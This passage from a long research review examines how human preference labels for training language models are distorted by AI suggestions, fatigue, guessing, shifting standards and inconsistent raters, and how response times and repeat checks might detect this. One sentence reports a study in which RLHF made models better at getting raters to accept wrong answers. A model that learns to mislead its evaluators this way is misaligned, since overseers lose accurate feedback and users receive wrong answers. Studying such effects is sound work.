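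The researchers also tried removing parts of the interface. Thirty-six new participants made three comparisons with each of three versions, or 108 per version. Accuracy was 66.7 percent with the full interface, 65.7 percent without the links and 63 percent without the shading for relevance. The first two differ by only one judgement out of 108, so these figures are weak evidence of which feature helps. Participants rated the full version most useful.

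Some people found the extra information distracting in simple comparisons, and one warned that reading only the claims could give a misleading picture of the whole response. Shi and colleagues agree that the method doesn't suit judgements of tone, style or coherence. But it could help when accuracy matters most, since a list of short claims may keep less of the confident tone that misled raters in the experiments by Hosking and colleagues.

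### Suggestions from an AI

An AI can also suggest the answer itself. This may save time, but it can cause anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested AI-suggested labels with 410 crowdworkers, who decided which themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in quotes from community discussions. The results therefore come from subjective labelling, not preference data. Five people labelled each quote. Some crowdworkers worked alone, and others saw the AI's labels, either as text or already highlighted on the screen.

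In the main dataset, people took longer with suggestions from GPT-4, averaging 66 to 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 seconds on their own. Those who got suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness, which may explain some of the difference. They reported more confidence in their answers, but did no better or worse on questions that tested basic understanding.

The suggestions changed which labels people chose. Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had produced. With suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the interface presented the suggestions. In one version of the task, the number of quotes assigned to the theme of basing vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19. A researcher studying why people got vaccinated could therefore reach a different conclusion from the same quotes.

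GPT-4 also appeared to be much better at the task when the crowd had seen its suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues compared its labels with the crowd's using an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and extra labels. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against people who had worked alone and 0.79 against people who had seen the suggestions.

Some of this change could be an improvement. With 20 possible themes, people may have missed some that they would have accepted as soon as someone pointed them out. The experiment can't distinguish such improvement from deference to the AI, because these themes have no answer key.

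Researchers can see how AI suggestions influence raters by showing the suggestions only after the raters have given their own answers. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) had five people score 100 chatbot replies from 1 to 5, then showed them a list of problems that GPT-4 had found and let them revise their scores. The raters did not see GPT-4's own scores. Agreement among the raters, measured as the average correlation between each person's scores and the group's, rose from 0.75 to 0.86. The correlation between their combined scores and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82.

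Mendonça and colleagues found that raters revised their scores only when GPT-4 had reported a problem, and usually lowered them. Many of these revisions may have been justified, since people in a separate check judged that 86 percent of GPT-4's decisions about problems were correct. But if an AI were better at finding faults in one kind of response than another, its lists of faults could influence which response raters chose.

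When all raters see the same AI suggestions, higher agreement is weak evidence of better labels, because their votes are no longer independent. Methods that estimate reliability from agreement would give the most weight to people who follow the AI, and a reward model trained on those labels would partly learn to reproduce the AI's suggestions. Mendonça and colleagues recorded each rater's first answer before showing any suggestion. This at least preserves one independent judgement, but it means asking each rater twice.

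### Instructions that ask too much

Developers can also try to improve labels by teaching raters how to judge. Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and training could help raters judge each criterion separately. But raters must also remember and apply each extra rule, and an experiment with simple computer games suggests there is a limit to how many they can manage.

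Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, asked people which of two short paths through a game they preferred. They taught some people to judge by the total points each path earned and others to judge by regret, which is how far a path falls short of the best possible play. Suppose one path collects a few coins worth a point each, while the other heads straight for a goal worth 50 but stops before reaching it. The first may have earned more points, but the second can have less regret. Adding up points takes only arithmetic, while judging regret also requires working out the best score still available from the end of each path.

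Both groups learned to apply their rule in the game they had trained on. In a follow-up, people learned a rule in one game and then had to use it in another game with different scoring. Those who had learned to add up points still did so, but those who had learned the regret rule followed it no more closely than people trained in neither rule.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the harder rule and then a new game overloaded people and tired them out. People in the regret group reported more trouble focusing and following their rule, which supports this. But the researchers also point out that untrained people's choices already fit the regret rule fairly well, so training had less room to change them. With ten people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

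If people already judge regret reasonably well by intuition, making them calculate it may add work without adding much accuracy. Rewording the question adds less work. In another experiment, with nine people per group, the researchers replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and choices shifted slightly but significantly towards the path with more points. They also tried to encourage people to judge by regret by asking which path reflected better decision-making, but this had no significant effect.

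## Fatigue and changes in judgement over time

A paid rater may judge comparisons for hours at a stretch. Even if no single comparison overloads her, her last judgements of the day may differ from her first. Fatigue is one of several possible causes, which need different remedies.

### Four changes that look alike

Tiredness makes a rater less able to do the work, so she misses errors she would have caught in the morning. Practice makes her better at it. A bored rater could still do the work well but stops trying. A rater's standard for which response is better can also shift, even if she stays alert and careful. After reading two hundred responses that open with a compliment, for example, she may start marking compliments down.

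The table shows what one would expect from each if the rater judged some comparisons twice.

| Cause | Speed | Repeated comparisons | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Slower, or faster if she starts skimming | More changes of mind, in no particular direction | Rest |
| Practice | Faster | Fewer changes of mind | Nothing needs fixing |
| Boredom | Faster | More changes of mind, in no particular direction | Different work, or a reason to care |
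| Shifting standard | About the same | Changes mostly in one direction | Going back over fixed examples |

Both practice and boredom can make raters faster, so speed alone doesn't show which is the cause. Agreement with other raters can fall for any reason except practice. Tired or bored raters may also start using a shortcut, such as picking the longer response, which would shift their judgements consistently towards longer responses.

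### What researchers have measured

*Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024) mentions in its conclusion signs of fatigue after an hour of annotating, but gives no measurement of them. Ten people at a large technology company labelled chatbot conversations, marking, for example, whether each message was relevant. Each person labelled for only 50 minutes, in two blocks of 25, so the hour presumably includes training and questionnaires.

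The study's only relevant result is that all ten people completed more labels in the second block than in the first, regardless of which of two labelling tools they used first. Henley and Piorkowski attribute this to learning, but they don't report whether the labels were correct, so people may also have become less careful.

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) covers a much longer period. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks, and the software recorded the time of every label.

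Agreement among the students labelling tweets fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. The median time between labels also fell, from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The early speed-up was probably due to practice rather than boredom. The largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, while agreement was stable, and more than half of the drop in agreement came between the fourth and fifth batches, after speed had levelled off. Students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they didn't.

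Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labelling on autopilot, but careful raters also produce runs by chance. With tweets in random order and labels in the same proportions as in the finished dataset, the average run is about 1.6. A batch that was 60 percent neutral, 30 percent negative and 10 percent positive would raise the average to about 1.85, even if the raters were just as careful.

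The strongest predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute of each other, 0.80 when the labels spanned between a minute and a day, and 0.65 when they spanned longer. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways.

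There are other explanations. Students labelled the same tweet at close to the same time in the early batches but far apart in the later ones (by more than 20 days on average in the last batch), so the time gap may be a proxy for anything else that changed over the project. The later batches coincided with tests and coursework deadlines, which could have left the students tired or distracted as well as harder to schedule. Three students who labelled the same tweet within a minute were also probably working through the list together, and they could have talked even though the software hid their labels from one another.

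Hidden repeats are more direct, because the same person judges the same item twice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) studied whether the frequent use of "rather than" in recent research papers annoys readers. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, in two batches. They worked in different random orders and did not know which papers the uses came from. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers. One researcher gave the same label again 76 percent of the time and the other 84 percent. Few of the changes involved the label "annoying".

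That suggests little drift, but repeats within a batch can't show a change between batches. Both researchers later labelled a separate set. For 2026 papers, the first researcher's rate of "annoying" labels rose from 11.5 percent in the original 1,000 to 17.9 percent in the later set, while the second researcher's fell from 8.3 to 5.0 percent. The two sets contained different uses, so some of this may be chance. Still, Zamaraeva and colleagues think the first researcher was becoming sensitized to the phrase, and that researcher reported noticing such an effect. The average of the two rates rose only from about 10 to 11 percent because the changes went in opposite directions.

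A rater's standard can also depend on what she has seen recently. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite Levari and colleagues (2018) for the finding that how common a category is in a sample can change how readily people apply it. This could affect preference data collected in several rounds if the model improves between them. As bad responses become rarer, raters may start to call mediocre ones bad. Choosing the better of two responses depends less on a fixed standard, but what raters mean by "much better" could still change.

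All three of these studies come from other kinds of labelling. Figures for preference data do exist. Du (2025), in *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, divided 15 professional annotators into three groups of five and reports how much quality each group lost per hour:

- 0.08 for raters who chose between two responses
- 0.06 for raters who used a five-point scale
- 0.03 for raters who used sliders to show how much they supported and opposed each response, a format that Du designed

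Du's result may be right, but it is too poorly documented to guide a choice of format or session length. Du doesn't explain what "quality" measures, how long the sessions lasted or how much individual raters varied. With only five people per format, one who tired quickly could account for much of a difference between formats. Surprisingly, raters who had to set four sliders reportedly took an average of 38 seconds per comparison, while those making a simple choice took 45.

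### What guessing does to the data

Suppose that a tired rater reads some comparisons carefully and guesses on the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe this with a simple model in which a careful label follows the true preference and a careless one is a coin flip. If a share p of people prefer a response and a share g of the labels are guesses, the response wins

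(1 − g) × p + g × 0.5

of the labels. With a true preference of 80 percent and 30 percent guesses, this is 0.56 + 0.15, or 71 percent, and the score gap falls from 1.39 to 0.90.

| True preference | Share of labels with 30% guesses | True score gap | Score gap with 30% guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 82% | 2.94 | 1.48 |
| 99% | 84% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

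Guessing shrinks large gaps more than small ones. If raters guess on 30 percent of labels, even a response that everyone prefers wins only 85 percent of them, so no gap can exceed about 1.73. A reward model fitted to these labels would still rank the responses correctly, but it would score a disastrous answer only moderately below a good one.

Collecting more labels can make up for the certainty lost when raters guess. If 80 percent of people prefer a response, a majority of five careful raters will pick it 94 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the labels are guesses, it takes eleven raters to reach 93 percent.

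Guessing shrinks score gaps equally for all kinds of comparison only if the guesses are spread evenly among them. A tired rater is probably more likely to guess when the responses are long or technical. Score gaps between long responses would then shrink while those between short ones stayed the same, and the reward model would learn to give quality less weight in long answers.

### What a shared shift does

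When tired raters use a shortcut, their errors no longer cancel out. Suppose two responses are equally good but one is longer. Tired raters supply 30 percent of the labels and pick the longer response 70 percent of the time, while the other raters split evenly. The longer response then gets

0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.56

of the labels. If the tired raters had guessed instead, it would get 50 percent. The next table shows how often a majority vote favours it, assuming that each vote is independent and has the same 30 percent chance of coming from a tired rater.

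| Number of votes | Chance that the longer response wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 61% |
| 11 | 66% |
| 101 | 89% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% |

Buying more labels only makes the error more certain, as in the earlier example of a bias towards length, although in this case rested raters don't have the bias. Training on vote shares would keep the target near 0.56 but wouldn't remove the bias.

The result also depends on how tired raters are distributed across comparisons. Suppose tired raters cast every vote on 30 percent of the comparisons, and rested raters cast every vote on the rest. With 101 votes per comparison, the longer response wins nearly all of the first group and half of the second, or about 65 percent overall. It would win 89 percent if every comparison had the same mix of tired and rested raters, although 56 percent of individual votes go to longer responses in both cases. The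 affected comparisons would also be easier to find when tired raters judge them separately, since the developer could look for times of day when longer responses win unusually often.

### The rater state hypothesis

Distress could cause a shared shift of this kind. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that emotional strain changes what raters prefer, and that the change then enters the trained model. They use "rater state" to mean a person's emotions, attention and self-regulation while labelling. A change in state harms the data only if the recorded label reflects the state instead of a stable judgement of the responses. If many raters work under the same conditions, they may all shift in the same direction.

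Distressing material could affect preference judgements in two ways. Raters who also label violent or abusive material for safety systems might carry the strain over into preference work, in which case their choices should change after they have done safety work. The preference work might also include distressing prompts itself, for example about self-harm or abuse, and raters' choices should then change within a session as they read more of these prompts.

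Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation, and that put off practical advice. They make five predictions:

1. The longer a rater's total exposure to distressing content, the more she prefers unconditionally validating responses.
2. Affected models show the pattern most strongly on prompts about trauma or loneliness, and least on factual questions.
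3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. When a user is distressed, affected models give more validation relative to coping strategies and other resources.
5. When a prompt is on the border between needing support and triggering a safety refusal, affected models are more likely to engage.

Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four are about models, which might behave as predicted because a company wanted a warmer chatbot. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge this. They contrast their second prediction with training that makes a model equally warm on every kind of prompt. But the prediction is also easy to satisfy, because a developer who simply wanted good answers would want the model to give more comfort to a grieving user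 than to someone asking about tax rates.

They acknowledge that direct evidence is lacking. The documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have faced disturbing material, high volumes and little support. Nobody has shown that preference raters underwent such a change, or that it affected any particular model. Their proposed pilot study would test only whether their measures of emotional style work, by comparing three training stages of Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose newly collected preference labels came from GPT-4o rather than people.

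The mathematical part of the argument is sounder, because it applies to any shared shift. If a share f of the labels comes from raters whose preferences have moved by δ, the overall preference moves by f × δ. For example, if the raters who supply 20 percent of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the score gap grows from zero to about 0.12. Correlation between raters makes the shift harder to measure precisely but doesn't change its average size.

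Reinforcement learning can then enlarge this small gap. With a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the reference model, ideal training multiplies the odds of producing the favoured response rather than the other by exp(gap/λ). If λ is 0.1, a gap of 0.12 multiplies these odds by about 3.3, and the 56 percent preference for length, which gives a gap of 0.24, multiplies them by about 11. The formula enlarges real differences in quality too, so the bias has most influence when two responses are otherwise close. Actual training rarely reaches the ideal solution.

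A company with timestamps and rater identities could look for such a shift now. Stable preferences over a session and from month to month would count against the hypothesis, once the company had allowed for changes in topic, model version and instructions. A standard evaluation wouldn't settle the question, because a reward model that has learned the strained raters' bias will score well if the same raters also produced the test labels.

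### Effects on the trained model

Researchers have studied how label errors affect training much more than they have studied fatigue itself. Liu and colleagues cite three 2024 papers, including one by Gao and colleagues, for the finding that trained models' performance is highly sensitive to noisy or flipped labels. They also cite reports of more than 20 percent noise in many preference datasets, though such estimates may count differences of taste as noise.

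Experiments often flip labels instead of replacing them with guesses, which makes the error rates look smaller than they are. A guess matches the original choice half the time, so flipping 30 percent of labels has the same effect as guessing on 60 percent. Guessing on 30 percent is equivalent to flipping 15 percent, which would probably have lowered the win rate of ordinary DPO by about six points in the experiment by Luo and colleagues described earlier.

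Other results suggest more tolerance of noisy labels. Afsharrad and colleagues replaced a quarter of their training labels at random and saw little change in their reward models. The two findings may be compatible, because Afsharrad and colleagues tested how well a reward model ranked responses, while Luo and colleagues judged the responses that a trained language model wrote.

All of these experiments used random errors, so they show what might happen if tired raters guess, but not what happens if tired raters all start to favour the same kind of response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work in other areas of machine learning where networks tolerated a lot of random error but learned systematic errors. The experiment by Wen and colleagues is closer to preference training. In it, RLHF made models better at getting raters to accept wrong answers. A shortcut that raters take only in the last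 hour of a session would probably have a weaker effect, because the labels from earlier hours would dilute it.

### Scheduling the work

Breaks and session limits are the obvious remedies for tiredness, but none of these studies tests them. How much they would help depends on how quickly the labels get worse. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 percent of a rater's labels are guesses in the first hour, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. For close comparisons, the value of a label is proportional to the square of the share of labels that aren't guesses, so a label from the fourth hour is worth 0.36/0.81, or 44 percent, of one from the first. If the developer pays the same for both, shorter sessions with more raters would be a better use of the money. If the share of guesses rose by only one percentage point an hour, shortening sessions would make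 little difference.

A developer could measure the real rate at which judgements change by randomly assigning raters to shorter and longer sessions on the same material. A break during the session would help distinguish tiredness from a shifting standard, because rest should reduce tiredness but wouldn't necessarily restore the original standard.

If every rater works through the comparisons in the same order, everyone is tired by the last ones, and the reward model may learn something false about the topics they cover. Giving each rater a different random order, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did, spreads the effect of fatigue over all topics. It also makes drift visible, because if raters choose the longer response more often late in the session, the order of the material can't be the reason.

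Random order doesn't remove a shift that affects everybody. In the example about length, mixing tired and rested labels on every comparison produced the 89 percent majority for the longer response. The bias would no longer favour one topic over another, but the developer would still have to measure and correct it.

Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having all raters label a batch within the same short period. This would probably raise agreement, and it could keep raters' interpretations of the instructions from drifting apart over several weeks. But the higher agreement could also come from raters being in a similar state. For example, three people who label a comparison at the end of the same long shift may all pick the longer response because they are tired. For preference data, it may be safer for raters to discuss difficult examples together at the start of each batch and then label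 at different times of day.

If distress is the problem, shorter sessions may not be enough. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest psychological support, fair pay and limits on exposure to disturbing content, which they argue could improve the data as well as the workers' wellbeing. Protecting workers is justified even if the labels don't improve.

A more elaborate approach is to choose raters according to how tired they are. In the master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, Mortágua (2025) simulated annotators whose mood and fatigue changed over the working day. A recommender system used these levels and each annotator's past accuracy to choose who labelled each item. On standard datasets, including one of handwritten digits, the simulated annotators made fewer errors than when the system ignored mood and fatigue. The trained model's accuracy also improved, but by less.

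The simulation assumed that tired annotators do worse, so it isn't surprising that avoiding them helped. It also gave the system their fatigue levels, which a developer would have to estimate from behaviour such as speed. In the Setswana study, the students sped up most while their agreement was still high, so a system that treated speed as a sign of fatigue could have taken work away from students who were simply getting better at it.

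## Detecting careless and unstable judgements

The students' speed was a poor guide to the quality of their work in the Setswana study. Developers still want to know whether a rater read both responses and would give the same answer again. They can time raters, repeat questions or hide test questions among the ordinary ones, but each check misses some bad labels and flags some good ones.

### Response times

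Psychologists use the drift-diffusion model to explain both what people choose and how long they take. In this model, a rater gathers evidence about two responses until she has enough to decide. The evidence starts at zero and moves towards the response she prefers at an average rate v, with random ups and downs. She picks the first response if the evidence reaches +a and the second if it reaches −a. The rate v represents the strength of her preference, and the bound a represents her caution.

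If a choice of the first response counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, the averages over many answers to the same comparison are

mean choice = tanh(av)

mean time = (a/v) × tanh(av),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The chance of picking the first response is 1/(1 + exp(−2av)), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a score gap of 2av. Dividing the mean choice by the mean time leaves v/a, the strength of the preference relative to the rater's caution. The table uses a = 1 and arbitrary units of time.

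| Strength of preference (v) | Picks the preferred response | Mean time | Mean choice divided by mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 2 |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 0.25 | 4 |

Decision times add the most information when preferences are strong. A hundred choices would barely distinguish the last two rows, but the mean time in the last row is about half as long. When preferences are weak, doubling v from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the share of choices for the preferred response from 55 to 60 percent but shortens the mean time by only 1 percent, so times add little.

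A quick answer can also come from someone who decides on very little evidence. Suppose a hasty rater has a = 0.5 and a weak preference of v = 0.5. Her mean time is 0.24, half that of the cautious rater with v = 2, although her preference is only a quarter as strong. A developer could tell the two apart from many answers to the same comparison, because the hasty rater picks her preferred response only 62 percent of the time. With one label per comparison, the developer can't tell whether a fast rater had a clear preference or hardly read the responses.

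These formulas also leave out the time a rater spends taking in the material before deciding. For two images, this time may be short and fairly constant. Two responses of 300 words each take two and a half minutes to read at 240 words a minute, and a rater who reads 10 percent more slowly needs about 15 seconds more. Those extra seconds could easily hide the difference in time between an easy decision and a hard one.

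A minimum time per judgement catches the most obvious careless ratings, since nobody reads 600 words in ten seconds. But it can miss careless raters who leave the page open and come back later, and it can wrongly flag careful raters who decide quickly, for example when one response opens with a refusal.

### Learning from choices and times

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) estimates preferences from repeated answers by dividing the mean choice by the mean response time. In simulations based on three real datasets, this method made fewer errors in identifying the best option than a method that used only choices, given the same total time.

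*Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) extends the idea to reward models, including neural networks, without needing repeated answers to each comparison. Its method has to predict the average response time for each comparison, so it uses a loss designed to make small errors in that prediction largely cancel out. If a were 1 and every comparison had the same v, the paper's formulas imply that a label with its response time would be worth about 1.2 labels without response times at v = 0.5, 7 at v = 2 and nearly 190 at v = 4.

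Those gains depend on people behaving as the model assumes. Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on preferences between images, and note that reading time may vary with the text in language tasks. Response times might also help a reward model adapt to a new rater. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified language model can't always infer a new rater's preferences from her choices alone, even with unlimited examples, but can if it also has her response times.

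*ResponseRank* makes a weaker assumption, that a rater's faster answers reflect stronger preferences than her own slower ones. It groups comparisons by rater, and optionally by text length, so that it never compares a fast reader with a slow one. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps.

The loss applies the Plackett-Luce formula to comparisons instead of responses, and adds an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero in last place. If a rater answered one comparison quickly and another slowly, and the reward model gives their chosen responses leads of g₁ and g₂, the probability of this ranking is

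exp(g₁)/(exp(g₁) + exp(g₂) + 1) × exp(g₂)/(exp(g₂) + 1).

With leads of 1.7 for the fast comparison and 0.5 for the slow one, this probability is 42 percent. If the leads are swapped, it falls to 17 percent, so training favours a larger lead for the faster comparison. The imaginary comparison pushes both leads above zero. A group with only one comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so developers can include labels without a recorded time.

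In simulations with raters who worked at different speeds, the method needed only 61 to 83 percent of the data to match Bradley-Terry. It did notably worse after the researchers shuffled the response times, so the times provided information. Bradley-Terry did better than another method that assumed an exact formula linking response time to preference strength and ignored differences in speed between raters.

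The researchers then tried the actual response times in MultiPref, the dataset with four labels per comparison, and found no useful signal. They suggest that the times were too long and varied because raters also had to state the strength of their preferences, judge several qualities and give reasons. This is plausible, but they didn't test it on a dataset with a simpler task.

When the researchers used agreement among the four raters to rank comparisons by strength of preference, the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the reward-model benchmark, rose by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry. Ranking by the strength that raters had stated raised it by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

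The agreement-based method matched Bradley-Terry's score with about 30 percent fewer comparisons, but it needed more labels. At four labels each, 70 comparisons need 280 labels, while the baseline would use one label for each of 100 comparisons. The main experiment also didn't include a model trained on vote shares, which contain much the same information as agreement. So the experiment supports using agreement when a developer already has repeat labels, but doesn't show that they are worth buying.

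Using speed as a sign of strength is also risky when raters are careless. If a rater stops reading for part of a session, her guesses will be among her fastest answers, and the method will count them as her strongest preferences. Comparing her speed only with her own speed on other answers doesn't prevent this, so a developer would have to find the stretches when she was guessing before using the method.

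### Repeated comparisons

Asking raters the same question again helps distinguish fast guesses from clear preferences. A rater who answers quickly and gives the same answer a week later probably has a clear preference, while one who often changes her answer may be guessing.

Even careful raters are normally somewhat inconsistent. The earlier formula for agreement between two raters also applies to two independent answers from one rater. If she picks a response 70 percent of the time, her two answers will match 58 percent of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found about the same rate when people had first called a response "slightly better". A developer who excluded people for changing their minds on close comparisons would lose many honest raters.

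Clear comparisons are a better test. If a rater guesses on a share g of them and always gives the same answer on the rest, her answers match with probability

(1 + (1 − g)²)/2.

A rater who guesses 30 percent of the time, and is otherwise consistent, will match their earlier answers on an average of 74.5 percent of repeats. This rater has about a 60 percent chance of matching on at least 15 of 20 repeats, compared with 2 percent for a rater who always guesses. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to identify someone who always guesses, but too few to measure less frequent guessing.

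In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. At least 20 other items should come before each repeat, so that raters don't simply remember their answers. In their example, repeating 5 percent of 10,000 items at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Those 500 extra labels also show how firm the raters' preferences are.

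Repeating a comparison with the two responses swapped is a stricter test than repeating it in the same order. A rater who always clicks on the left passes the same-order test but picks the other response after the swap. A rater who always picks the longer response passes both tests.

### Non-attitudes and reworded questions

People may also change their answers because they have no opinion. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were only weakly related. He concluded that many respondents were reporting non-attitudes, answers that didn't reflect any opinion. In other cases, people have relevant views but construct a preference on the spot, so the answer depends on what the question brings to mind.

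Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for both problems before deciding how to combine labels. The two problems need different remedies. Training on a weak preference can be reasonable, such as when a rater picks the same response in 75 percent of contexts, but if she has no preference, her label contains no information about what she wants.

They looked for both problems in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. Both used 100-point scales rather than comparisons. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored and called the two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

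| Dataset | Pairs of similar prompts | Scores at least 15 points apart | Rate for the median rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 (36%) | 37% |

These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical responses. In the others, the rater may have scored the two responses differently because one was better. The PRISM figures also conflict. In a robustness check with the same similarity threshold, 55 percent of 43,933 pairs were inconsistent, which is close to the median rater's rate but far from 20 percent.

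The 673 observations in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected different scores for four of those pairs. By the definitions in the appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" results came from people who scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

The results also depend on the threshold. In a wider set of similar prompts, 54 percent of PRISM pairs and 37 percent of PluriHarms pairs differed by at least 15 points. Requiring a difference of two standard deviations instead, calculated separately for each rater, lowered the rates to 21 and 15 percent.

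Repeated ratings of an identical response give clearer evidence. In 44 cases, a PRISM rater gave the same response from the same model two scores at least 15 points apart, and the average difference was 35 points. One person gave a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model.

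The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement errors such as not reading the response, and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion. They chose the cases because the scores were far apart, so we can't tell how common such changes are without the total number of exact repeats, including those with similar scores.

The classification also depended heavily on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly have a preference about. They classified all 18 cases of generic small talk as non-attitudes, partly because they couldn't think of a reason to prefer one reply to another. But a rater who had no idea what score to give a greeting might still have chosen consistently between a polite reply and a rude one.

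Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these problems are especially common in judgements about values. But only 4 of the 44 exact repeats involved ethical or political content, and they classified none of those as non-attitudes. The evidence that raters lack opinions comes mainly from greetings and factual questions, where an unstable score probably does less harm to the trained model.

Rewording a question gives better evidence about people's values. Three of the PluriHarms pairs contained what the researchers considered the same request in different words, and a person's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. The rate was 5 percent for two harmless questions about Goldman Sachs executives but 24 percent for two requests about disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person scored one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

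The average score also differed by 15 points between the two reactor prompts, so the wording affected the group and not just a few erratic people. Dropping inconsistent raters may not remove such an effect. But one prompt mentioned ignoring alarms and the other mentioned maximizing power, and some readers may have thought the second goal was less dangerous. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three pairs and one researcher decided which were equivalent.

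### Does removing inconsistent raters help?

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, removing highly inconsistent raters changes the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of PluriHarms prompts. That would make filtering an important decision, but the measure they used for this result doesn't involve repeated or reworded questions.

They grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected in a random selection of the same number of that person's scores, and treated a low ratio as a sign of consistency. But prompts on one theme can differ widely in how harmful they are. A rater who scores a mild request and a severe one both at 90 looks consistent, while one who scores them 40 and 90 looks inconsistent, even if she would give the same scores next week.

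This could also explain why raters with low ratios gave higher harm scores. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes judgements more permissive, but raters who distinguish mild requests from severe ones will also give some lower scores. Filtering by this measure might therefore remove raters who make useful distinctions.

The researchers also divided raters at the median for consistency, so "removing inconsistent raters" means dropping half of them. Average harm scores differed by 13.2 points between the two halves. The overall average lies midway between them, so dropping the less consistent half would raise it by about 6.6 points, not the 13 points that the abstract suggests.

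For the majority labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. The majority changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how these counts lead to 18.6 percent. It also doesn't report what happens with randomly chosen halves, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

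Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting by their measures improves a reward model. An experiment could train models on labels from consistent raters, inconsistent raters and a random selection, then test them on comparisons labelled by other people. Each model would need the same number of training labels, because filtering also reduces the amount of data. If consistency proves useful, a developer could use it to set the rater weights described earlier.

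Screening raters before hiring them is unlikely to replace such tests. In the mixed-effects analysis, raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. The ratios also varied gradually from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters to exclude.

Consistency checks also can't detect a stable misunderstanding. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can give consistent answers to different questions. A developer can find this problem by asking raters to explain their choices, or by splitting "helpful" into more specific questions. An "unsure" option could also reduce non-attitudes, if choosing it doesn't count against the rater.

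### Gold questions and attention checks

A gold question looks like an ordinary comparison, but the developer already knows the correct label, for example because one response contains an arithmetic mistake. Unlike repeats, gold questions test whether a rater is correct as well as consistent.

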